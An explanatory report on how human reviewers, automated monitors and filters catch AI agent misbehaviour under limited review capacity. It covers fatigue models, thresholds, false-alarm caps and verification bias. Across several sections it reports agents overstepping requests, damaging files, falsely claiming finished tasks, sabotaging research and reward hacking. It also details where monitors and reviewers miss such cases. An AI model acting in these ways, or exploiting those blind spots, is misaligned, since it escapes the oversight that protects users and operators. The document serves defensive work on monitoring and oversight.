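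Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants used one of three arrangements:

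| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People who received fewer prompts did not reject more of the unrequested actions. The 67% is somewhat inflated, because participants who had set a rule of "never" for a category did not see prompts for it and would probably have refused. Including the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the unrequested actions still went ahead. Most participants had chosen "ask me" for most categories, which only postponed the decision.

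Yan's participants can't have been very tired after at most 18 prompts. Those who decided on every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. They may also have approved some actions because they wanted them. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Because 7 of the 18 actions were unrequested, we can learn little from the study about how people would perform if such actions were rare.

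The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt had not given enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

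*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed approval designs and found that many approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. Looking at the command for longer doesn't help a user who can't tell what it will do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't establish that the diffs caused the extra care, but diffs do give people something concrete to check.

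Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may have shifted their attention from individual steps to the direction of the whole task. That works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as tasks get longer and the number of agents grows.

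### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Sending people more requests could let more harm through if each request makes the next one less likely to get proper attention. Turan (2026) builds a small model of this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, an automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions below a threshold run and escalates the rest to a person for approval.

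The model uses 125 coding-agent actions that Turan labelled by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He chose many of them because they were ambiguous or deceptive. He then had language models label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Fleiss' kappa compares how often several reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how frequently they use each label:

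kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree about 71% of the time. In Turan's test, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The reviewers were three prompts to a language model, so the test can show that the labels are contestable, but not how often human reviewers would disagree.

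The model then replaces the reviewers with a formula for a single reviewer who tires. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

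Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too few, some run without anyone seeing them. If it escalates too many, some reach the reviewer after fatigue has set in. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
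|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, a reviewer who sees every action does worse than one who sees about two-thirds of them. The study had no human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and he says that the result follows from it and would have to be tested on real reviewers. The best review rates, 64% to 72%, also depend on his choice of actions. He counts both actions that need approval and actions that should be blocked as dangerous, which makes 83 of the 125 dangerous. These rates are therefore no guide for an organisation where one trajectory in a thousand is bad.

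The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer works. In the model, a harmless action that arrives early uses up attention the reviewer needs later for a dangerous one. If the reviewer instead received all the escalated actions at once and started with those with the highest risk scores, escalating more would only add low-scoring actions to the end of the pile, where they could not tire the reviewer before the high-scoring ones. The tired reviewer would still catch a fifth of any dangerous actions among them, which would otherwise all run unseen, so escalating everything would let the least harm through. Reviewers can use this order after the task is finished, but not in blocking review, where the agent must wait for an answer on each action before it can go on.

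Turan credits FALCON with the idea of a reviewer who tires. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present this method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. FALCON assigns each image in a series to either an AI system or a human expert for classification, based partly on how many images the expert has already handled. In FALCON, the expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Only images sent to the expert add to fatigue, and the expert starts each session fresh.

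In tests on four image collections, FALCON outperformed methods that assumed constant human accuracy. The human experts in these tests were also simulated, with errors drawn from the assumed curve. Zhang and colleagues based the curve's shape on cognitive psychology research, but that research did not measure people reviewing AI agents. They also cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical, although one case cannot show that the workload caused the error.

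Both models probably assume that fresh reviewers catch too much. Turan's reviewer starts with a detection rate of 100% and FALCON's example starts at 90%, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Fatigue will also depend on the kind of review. Under Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, someone who did 32 reviews a day and recovered overnight would still recognise about 98% of bad trajectories. The same curve predicts very poor detection for a developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day. Nobody knows whether 25 is the right capacity for either job.

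### Errors by fresh reviewers

A reviewer with plenty of time and few cases can also be wrong. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues gave 25 auditors records of research projects and asked whether the researcher had deliberately sabotaged the work (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, 2026). A human researcher had produced all 22 records, and 12 contained sabotage. The auditors completed 104 audits, with up to 90 minutes of active work on each. They could use AI assistants and run experiments, and they knew that each record had a 50% chance of containing sabotage.

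Their judgements reached an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. They put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more, which counts here as a flag, in 51% of the audits of sabotaged records and 31% of the audits of honest ones. More time brought little clear improvement, with an AUROC of 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.56 after 60. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same records but could not run experiments, reached 0.73, though the difference from the human auditors could be due to chance.

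These cases were difficult because an expert had tried to mislead the auditors. Most misbehaviour by today's agents is easier to recognise. For example, a reviewer who sees a vague request followed by a command that deletes shared branches does not need 90 minutes to spot the problem. The study is therefore a poor guide to average reviewer accuracy, but it shows how low accuracy can fall when the evidence is subtle, even for attentive people with good tools.

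Reviewers also make errors, so the base-rate problem recurs when they check flagged trajectories. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of records contained sabotage, about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct. In the invented week, 500 randomly chosen flags include about 37 bad trajectories and 463 acceptable ones. Reviewers with the same error rates as these auditors would judge 19 of the bad trajectories and about 144 of the acceptable ones to be misbehaviour, so only 12% of their verdicts of misbehaviour would be right.

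A second opinion can help with cases like these. Shenoy and colleagues scored how well auditors identified the specific sabotage, giving half credit for partial answers. Taking the better of two audits for each act of sabotage raised the average score from 21.9% to 33.9%, but this assumes that someone can tell which auditor was right. Two such audits take up to three hours of human work, enough time for 12 ordinary reviews in the invented organisation.

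## How does a fixed quota change what gets caught?

The organisation in the invented example gets 1,079 flags a week but can review only 500, so more than half go unread. If reviewers take flags in the order they arrive, they find about 37 of the 80 bad trajectories that the monitor flagged, and they would find more if the monitor flagged fewer trajectories overall.

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the monitor's detection rate to 60% and its false-alarm rate to 0.35%. The monitor then flags 60 bad trajectories and about 350 acceptable ones. Reviewers can read all 410 flagged trajectories, so they find all 60 of the bad ones flagged and have 90 reviews left.

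| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flags reviewed | Bad trajectories found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 1% | 1,079 | 500 | 37 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.35% | 410 | 410 | 60 |

### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers

The usable threshold is the loosest one whose flags people have time to read, because a correct flag that nobody opens does no more good than a miss. A test without reviewers doesn't account for unread flags, so the loose setting looks better in it. That setting flags a third more of the misbehaviour than the strict one. It also has the larger gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate, at 79 percentage points against about 60, and one common rule is to choose the threshold with the largest gap.

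The threshold should also leave some review capacity unused. At 410 flags a week, the queueing formula from the previous section gives a mean delay of about 27 minutes of working time between a flag and its finished review. A threshold that produced 499 flags a week would catch perhaps three more bad trajectories, but the mean delay would rise to a full working week.

The organisation can get the same benefit without changing the threshold if reviewers always open the highest-scoring flag waiting. They then review the 410 flags above the strict threshold before the other 669. This is more flexible than a strict threshold because reviewers can go further down the list in a quiet week and stop earlier when a colleague is ill.

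If reviewers read the highest-scoring flags first, low-scoring flags can wait forever. The organisation therefore needs a rule for when flags expire, and it should count expired flags as unread rather than as cleared. If the monitor outputs only yes or no, reviewers have no scores to sort by and go back to reading flags in order of arrival.

### What one more review finds

The 669 flags between the two settings contain only 20 bad trajectories, or about 3%. This is the marginal yield: the number of extra bad trajectories found divided by the number of extra reviews. It can be calculated by putting the changes between two settings into the precision formula:

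marginal yield = (base rate × rise in detection rate) ÷ (base rate × rise in detection rate + (1 − base rate) × rise in false-alarm rate)

Going from the strict to the loose setting raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.65 points, which again gives 3%. Reviewers need about 1.7 hours for each bad trajectory they find in the first 410 flags, and about 8.4 hours for each one they find in the next 669.

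Precision at the loose setting is 7.4%, averaged over both groups. The 3% figure is the right one for deciding whether to hire, because a new reviewer would check the trajectories that the current reviewers don't reach. One more full-time reviewer could do 160 reviews a week and would find about five more bad trajectories, whereas a manager using 7.4% would expect about twelve.

Yields fall in a similar way in real test data. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the system's records show otherwise, for example by announcing a refund that never went through. He trained a simple classifier to rank simulated customer-service conversations by how likely they were to contain such a claim. He then calculated what people would find if they reviewed the top 5%, 10% or 20%. About 7% of the conversations contained a false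 claim. For every 1,000 conversations, his figures imply the following:

| Reviews | False claims found in this group | Marginal yield | Precision over all reviews so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 36 | 72% | 72% |
| Next 50 | 14 | 28% | 50% |
| Next 100 | 12 | 12% | 31% |

If a team reviewed 200 conversations, the last 100 would have a yield of 12%, not much better than the 7% it would get by picking at random. The team might still conclude that it should review more, because almost a third of all 200 flags would be confirmed. These yields are rough, since the 95% interval for the first precision figure alone runs from 57% to 86%. They are probably also too high for real use, because Advani trained the classifier to separate false claims from genuine successes and left out conversations in which the agent admitted failure.

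An organisation can't safely rely on such a curve if it was measured on a different kind of work. Advani's classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks from areas they were trained on, but only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

### Two monitors that change places

A fixed budget can also change which monitor an organisation should buy. Suppose a supplier offers the invented organisation a second monitor, and both rank a week's trajectories by suspicion:

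| Reviews per week | Bad trajectories found with the current monitor | Bad trajectories found with the new monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 85 | 96 |

The current monitor is very good at ranking blatant cases at the top of the list, but it barely separates other misbehaviour from acceptable work. The new one gives fairly high scores to nearly all misbehaviour, but also to a lot of acceptable work. Joining the known points on each ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.92 for the current monitor and 0.96 for the new one. A buyer who chose by AUROC would switch to the new monitor and find 18 fewer bad trajectories a week. With ten times as many reviewers, the new monitor would be the right choice.

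### A budget expressed as false alarms

Researchers who test monitors don't know how many reviewers a future user will have, so they often express the budget as a cap on the false-alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues do this in their benchmark of about 6,200 simulated trajectories. In some of these, a user or outside text leads an agent to do harm. They measure how much of the harm each monitor catches if it may flag at most 10% of harmless trajectories.

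Their cap applies only to harmless trajectories, so an operator can set the threshold without knowing how common misuse is. When misuse is rare, nearly all flags are false, so capping false alarms is almost the same as capping flags. We convert a review budget into such a cap by subtracting the correct flags from the number of reviews and dividing by the number of harmless trajectories. In the invented week, that is (500 − 63) ÷ 99,900, or about 0.44%.

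A 10% cap on the false alarm rate would allow 9,990 false alarms in that week, about 20 times the review budget. A monitor that does well at 10% may be of little use to this organisation, and some monitors can't be set anywhere near 0.44%.

If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 15% of harmless trajectories, even the strictest threshold flags that entire 15%. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum false-alarm rate the saturation floor. The operator of such a monitor can't meet a 10% cap on false alarms except by flagging nothing at all.

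This happened often in their tests. They tried 14 sets of monitoring instructions with one model, Gemma 4, on one of the benchmark's two kinds of misuse. Four sets had no usable threshold, because the monitor gave its top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless trajectories. One of the four had an AUROC of 0.907, but the monitor gave its top score to 15% of harmless trajectories. Another set of instructions had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.904, but had a usable threshold at which the monitor caught 78% of the harmful trajectories. With a cap of 2%, five of the six main combinations of instructions and type of misuse had no usable threshold.

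Coarse scores also leave gaps between the available thresholds. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each step a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. With the threshold at 10, it flagged none of the harmless trajectories and 55% of the harmful ones. At 9, it flagged about 14% of the harmless ones, which was over the cap. An operator willing to accept false alarms on 5% or 10% of harmless trajectories would still have had to set the threshold at 10. Most of the other models averaged five scores for each step, which allows finer thresholds. But GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole numbers and caught up to 97% of harmful trajectories within the cap, so coarse scores don't always prevent a high catch rate.

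A monitor without a usable threshold can still help people who review after the task. Suppose the monitor in the invented week gives its top score to 80 bad trajectories and 2% of the acceptable ones, so that 2,078 trajectories tie for the top score. If reviewers draw 500 of them at random, they find about 19 bad ones, far fewer than the 63 they would find with a well-graded score. Asking the monitor a second question about the tied cases, such as how much harm each could do, might separate them.

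### Very low rates and small tests

An operator who needs a false-alarm rate of 0.35% will struggle to confirm that a monitor achieves it. As with METR's 1,014 benign trajectories, a test with no false alarms still leaves some doubt about the true rate. Pramod and colleagues measured false alarms for one type of misuse on 525 harmless trajectories. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of almost 0.6%, which would produce about 570 false alarms in the invented week, more than the organisation could review.

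Many tests are even smaller. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of monitors that tell users about important decisions an agent made for them, used 50 harmless samples per benchmark. With so few samples, one false alarm changes the measured rate by 2 percentage points, and even if there were none, the true rate could be nearly 6%. The study's method produced fewer false alarms in eight of nine comparisons. A test this small can be used to compare methods in this way, but not to predict how many flags an operator should expect.

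Setting a threshold on a small sample is just as unreliable. Pramod and colleagues used 58 harmless trajectories to choose thresholds that should have produced a 10% false-alarm rate. On the remaining harmless trajectories, the actual rates ranged from 1.3% to 13%. In the invented week, those rates would produce about 1,300 to 13,000 false alarms. Tied scores caused part of the error, because a threshold can't separate trajectories with the same score.

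A developer would need to see roughly 96 false alarms to measure a false alarm rate of 0.35% to within about a fifth of its value. That would take about 27,000 harmless trajectories, more than most organisations could label by hand.

The organisation can control the number of flags without labels. It can sort last week's 100,000 scores and set the threshold so that only as many as reviewers can handle fall above it. It still needs labelled trajectories to estimate how much misbehaviour scores above the threshold, but an error in that estimate won't add flags to the queue.

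This works as long as next week's activity resembles last week's. Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request before doing anything harmful. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's own actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, even though their thresholds kept false alarms on ordinary traffic to 10%. A sudden rise in requests that the agent rightly refuses could therefore fill the reviewers' week with false alarms.

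### Tasks, actions, minutes and teams

A quota's unit matters even when review hours stay the same, partly because a small error rate per action can become a large one per task, as with Anthropic's automated check.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector on individual tool calls, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless ones. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of the agent's runs would have contained at least one. Only 59% did, because flags tended to cluster in the same runs. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer has to check about 5% of harmless calls. But if a flag halts the agent, 59% of runs would be interrupted, so the operator needs a much stricter threshold.

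Suppose each of the invented organisation's trajectories has 40 actions and errors are independent. To keep false alarms to 0.35% of acceptable trajectories, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,400 harmless actions.

When flagged actions cluster in the same trajectories, a quota of actions also covers fewer trajectories. If each flagged trajectory contains five flagged actions, reviewing 500 actions covers only 100 trajectories. The second flag in a trajectory takes less time to review than the first because the reviewer already knows what the agent was doing, so it makes sense to group flags by trajectory before assigning them to reviewers.

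Whether a quota counts trajectories or minutes affects which flagged trajectories a team chooses to review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that short trajectories take 10 minutes to review and 5% of the flagged ones are bad, while long ones take 250 minutes and 20% are bad. A team with a quota of trajectories finds four times as many bad ones per review by choosing the long ones, but 500 such reviews would take over 2,000 hours. A team with a quota of minutes will neglect the long ones, because it needs 1,250 minutes to find a bad trajectory among them and only 200 among the short ones. That may be a mistake if agents can do more damage in long tasks, so the team should also consider how serious the misbehaviour would be.

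Dividing the quota equally among teams creates a different problem, because one team can run out of reviews while others have some left over. Suppose ten teams in the invented organisation run 10,000 trajectories each, and each has 50 reviews a week. One team's agents produce half of all the misbehaviour, which is plausible because a single user accounted for almost half of one type of severe case in the SWE-chat sessions. At the strict threshold, that team gets about 65 flags, of which 30 are correct. It can review only 50, so it finds about 23 of the bad trajectories. The other nine teams get about 38 flags each, review them all and together find another 30 bad trajectories.

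The organisation now finds 53 bad trajectories instead of 60, and about 105 reviews go unused elsewhere. It could solve this by letting teams transfer their unused reviews to other teams. Keeping some review time within each team may still make sense, because people who know the work can better judge whether an unusual action was permitted.

| Quota counted in | What it holds steady | How it can mislead |
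|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number of trajectories opened | Hours grow if tasks get longer |
| Actions | Number of steps checked | Many reviews may fall in a few trajectories |
| Minutes | Cost of reviewing | Long trajectories look like poor value |
| Teams | Minimum coverage for each team | Reviews go unused in one team while flags wait in another |

### When traffic doubles

Suppose the invented organisation's agents now produce 200,000 trajectories a week, of which 200 are bad, and the budget stays at 500 reviews. The strict threshold flags about 819 trajectories, including 120 bad ones. If reviewers check the flags in order of arrival, they find about 73 of those 120 before the budget runs out.

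The organisation can tighten the threshold again. If the monitor then detects 45% of bad trajectories at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, it raises about 490 flags and reviewers find 90 bad trajectories.

| | 100,000 trajectories, strict threshold | 200,000 trajectories, tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 410 | 490 |
| Precision | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| Bad trajectories found | 60 | 90 |
| Bad trajectories not found | 40 | 110 |

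Reviewers find more misbehaviour and a larger share of flags is correct, so the figures that managers can see have improved. But the number of bad trajectories that nobody finds has almost tripled, while traffic has only doubled.

A quota set at 0.5% of trajectories would grow to 1,000 reviews and keep the detection rate the same, but double the review time to 250 hours a week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that when people must review every action and nobody adds staff, reviewers tend to skim, queues to stall or teams to weaken the check. It recommends converting any error rate into an expected number of cases for people to review before adopting it. That calculation needs repeating whenever traffic grows.

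### Filters between monitor and reviewer

An automated filter between the monitor and the reviewers can also keep false alarms from using up the quota. The filter is usually a language model that checks each flagged trajectory more closely and dismisses the flags it classifies as false.

Suppose the invented organisation keeps the loose threshold and adds a filter that passes 90% of correct flags and 30% of false alarms. Of the 1,079 flags, 72 correct ones and about 300 false alarms reach the reviewers. They can read all 372, which is fewer reviews than with the strict threshold, and find 72 bad trajectories instead of 60.

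The filter has to use information that the monitor's score leaves out, such as the user's original instructions or the state of the files afterwards. A filter that uses the same evidence as the monitor will mostly dismiss the flags with the lowest scores, which raising the threshold would do without a filter.

The filter in this example also dismisses eight correct flags a week, and nobody sees them. It would be easy to make a filter that sends reviewers fewer false alarms by dismissing more of everything. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, provide a good example. In their system, several AI agents work on a task together, and a cheap model called Jev, which can only choose from fixed options, screens their work. Work that passes goes ahead, and anything Jev flags goes to a larger language model for a second review. They planted errors in mathematics and programming tasks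 and compared Jev with two other screeners:

| Screener | Sound work wrongly flagged (mathematics, programming) | Planted errors flagged (mathematics, programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0%, 0.7% | 61%, 45% |
| Jev | 4.0%, 6.7% | 95%, 91% |
| Larger language model | 1.3%, 5.3% | 97%, 92% |

Someone choosing a model only by its false alarms would pick the small one, which missed 39% of the errors in mathematics and 55% of those in programming. The study used artificial errors and a model as the second reviewer, so the results don't show how much human time this kind of screening would save.

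### Multiplying the stages

A person can recognise misbehaviour only if it gets through every earlier stage. The share that the whole process detects is therefore a product:

overall detection = share monitored × monitor detection × filter pass rate × reviewer accuracy

Suppose a monitor covers 25% of trajectories and flags 80% of the bad ones it covers, a filter passes 90% of correct flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the bad trajectories they open. Of 100 bad trajectories, the monitor covers 25 and flags 20, the filter passes 18, and reviewers recognise about 14. Overall detection is 14.4%, so the organisation misses about 86% of bad trajectories even though three of the four rates are at least 80%.

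The formula holds only if people open every flag the filter passes. If they have time for only half, overall detection also halves, to 7.2%.

Monitoring everything would help most, raising the 14.4% to 57.6%. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 18%, as would a perfect monitor, and a perfect filter would raise it to 16%. With the false-alarm rates used above, monitoring everything would increase the reviewers' workload from about 93 flags a week to 372, which the organisation has the capacity to review.

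Each rate has to be calculated only over the bad trajectories that reach that stage. The first is the share of *bad* trajectories that the monitor covers, which could be well below 25% if the organisation monitors its established agents but not its experimental ones. The filter pass rate has to be the share of correct flags that pass, because a filter that passes a third of all flags might pass nearly all the correct ones or very few.

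Multiplying detection rates from separate tests can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose half of all misbehaviour is obvious and half is subtle, and that the monitor and the reviewers each catch all of the obvious cases and 60% of the subtle ones. Each has an average detection rate of 80%, and multiplying the two gives 64%. The true combined rate is 68%, because the cases that reach the reviewers are easier than average. An organisation can avoid this error by sending known bad trajectories through the whole process and counting how many are caught.

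### Selective escalation

The calculations so far assume that reviewers do not read cases any better when they have fewer of them. If their attention does improve with fewer cases, selecting cases has a further benefit.

The main evidence comes from Kale and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. They compared selective escalation, in which people are sent only selected cases, with overseeing everything. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, selective escalation increased the detection rate by about 15%. The summary doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. A detection rate of 60% would rise to 69% if the gain is relative, and to 75% if it is in percentage points.

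The test used an artificial setting with covert misbehaviour, and the result may not apply to ordinary software review or to other false-alarm rates. In the invented week, the loose setting has a false-alarm rate of 1% and produces twice as many false alarms as reviewers can read. The result supports selecting cases to review over spreading attention across all of them, but it is too narrow to use as a forecast.

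*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests selecting cases by their likely consequences, whether the action is reversible, how unusual it is and whether monitors disagree about it. Nobody has measured how well this list works, but it addresses a weakness of ranking by suspicion alone, which would put a probable exaggeration in a status report ahead of a possible deletion of customer data.

### Searching many trajectories together

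Some misbehaviour is invisible in any single trajectory. A user might spread a harmful project over several conversations, each of which looks harmless. A monitor that scores one trajectory at a time will give all of them low scores, and changing the threshold or review budget won't fix that.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a system built for such cases. Meerkat first sorts similar trajectories into groups and subgroups. An AI agent, given a description of the forbidden behaviour, then searches the groups and looks more closely at those that seem likely to contain it. It then identifies sets of trajectories that together show a violation and gives every trajectory a score.

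One test of Meerkat used collections of about 120 or 600 trajectories, with parts of a harmful project hidden among harmless ones. Meerkat did better than monitors that read trajectories one by one, but every method got worse as the share of harmless trajectories grew. Average precision summarises how near the top of a ranked list the bad trajectories appear, with 1 as the best score. In the larger biology collections, it was close to 0 for the one-by-one monitor and 0.142 for Meerkat with the Qwen3.5 model, so reviewers working down Meerkat's list would still have found mostly false alarms.

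The search is also unreliable on hard cases. On one cybersecurity collection, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of computing effort. The number of runs that ranked the trajectories better than chance rose from one in ten at the lowest level to five in ten at the highest, which used about 13 times as much reasoning. For reward hacking, where a single trajectory usually contains the evidence, Meerkat's advantage over ordinary monitors was consistent but smaller.

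Meerkat searched 364 trajectories from the top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of how well agents work on a computer's command line. It found that the entry's software had been supplying the model with answers, and Stein and colleagues confirmed the findings by hand. When they replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place.

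Even the largest of these collections is much smaller than the invented organisation's 100,000 trajectories a week. Misbehaviour also made up at least 1% of the collections with planted cases. The organisation would probably have to search one user, project or type of task at a time.

Grouping could still save review time on ordinary flags. Suppose 300 of the 999 false alarms in the invented week have the same cause, such as a test that always fails on one machine. A reviewer who reads ten of them and closes the rest together saves 290 reviews, or more than 72 hours. But if one of those 290 trajectories is bad, the reviewer would close it too, so the group should contain only cases in which the agent did essentially the same thing.

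## What can be learned by reviewing actions nobody suspects?

At the strict threshold, reviewers in the invented organisation read all 410 flagged trajectories each week and find 60 bad ones. Another 40 bad trajectories are among the 99,590 unflagged ones, which nobody opens. A detection rate calculated from the reviewers' verdicts would be 60 out of 60, or 100%. A monitor that caught only ten bad trajectories a week would also seem to catch 100%, because reviewers who open only flagged trajectories can never record a miss.

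The reviewers have 90 reviews a week to spare. If they use them to check randomly chosen actions, the organisation can estimate how much its monitor misses, although the estimate will be very rough for a long time.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A biopsy is more trouble than a scan, so doctors mostly order one for patients whose scan was abnormal. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes (1983) for the finding that this selection can bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

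Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme of 500 people:

| | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal scan** | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| **Normal scan** | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a detection rate of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, and 5 of them had cancer. If the same proportion applies to all 400, the scan missed 50 cancers. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans had cancer, so the corrected detection rate is 67 ÷ (67 + 50), or 57%. The uncorrected figures also overstate the false alarm rate, at 42% of healthy people instead of 9%.

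This correction, from Begg and Greenes, takes the proportions among people who had the definitive test and applies them to people who did not have it but had the same screening result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for several screening tests, which would suit an organisation that runs more than one monitor.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose people with worrying symptoms, 5 in 40 would be too high a rate for the other 360. User complaints about agents cause the same problem. If users complain about ten unflagged trajectories and reviewers find that five are bad, the organisation has found five misses, but it can't conclude that half of all unflagged trajectories are bad.

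Researchers often overlook the bias even though the correction is simple. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Selective labels and retraining

A closely related problem in machine learning is called selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in 2017. It arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of software that predicts whether defendants will fail to appear in court. Its developers can observe that outcome only for defendants whom a judge released before trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the judge may also have had information that the software lacks. Released defendants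 may therefore differ from detained ones whose files look the same.

In the invented organisation, the monitor's threshold determines which trajectories get a verdict. If developers retrain the monitor on those verdicts, each week's 60 bad and 350 acceptable trajectories can teach it to raise fewer false alarms, but they include no examples of the bad trajectories it missed. Adding the unflagged trajectories as examples of acceptable work would make things worse, because it would label 40 bad trajectories a week as acceptable and train the monitor to keep passing them.

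Statistical corrections can't fill this gap by themselves. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), they commonly assume that every case had some chance of entering the labelled data, but this is rarely true of selective labels. In the invented organisation, an unflagged trajectory has no chance of being labelled if people review only flags. With 90 random reviews a week, its chance is about 1 in 1,100.

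### What 90 random reviews can measure

Since 40 of the 99,590 unflagged trajectories are bad, reviewers who check 90 of them at random each week will find an average of 0.036 bad ones a week, or about one every 28 weeks.

A week without finds still puts a limit on how common misses can be. If a share p of unflagged trajectories is bad, a random review has a chance of 1 − p of finding nothing, and n reviews have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all finding nothing. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

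(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 90 reviews and no finds, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 90, or about 3.3%. At that rate there would be about 3,300 misses a week, more than 80 times the true number. A manager can therefore learn almost nothing about rare misbehaviour from a report of "90 random checks, no problems found".

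Reviewers can expect about 1.9 finds in a year of 4,680 random reviews. The next table shows how the organisation's estimates would vary with the actual number of finds, assuming that the monitor's flags continue to yield 60 bad trajectories a week.

| Bad trajectories found in a year of random review | Chance of this result | Estimated misses per week | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
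| 0 | 15% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 29% | 21 | 74% |
| 2 | 27% | 43 | 59% |
| 3 | 17% | 64 | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 85 | 41% |

Two finds would give an estimate close to the truth, but the 95% range would run from about 5 to 154 misses a week, which corresponds to detection rates from 92% down to 28%. The organisation also couldn't tell whether its misses had doubled from one year to the next, because the expected number of finds would rise only from about two to about four.

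Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical data. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUROC of 0.75 and a tenth had the definitive test. The middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as wide a spread as a fully checked study of 100 people would give. One published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

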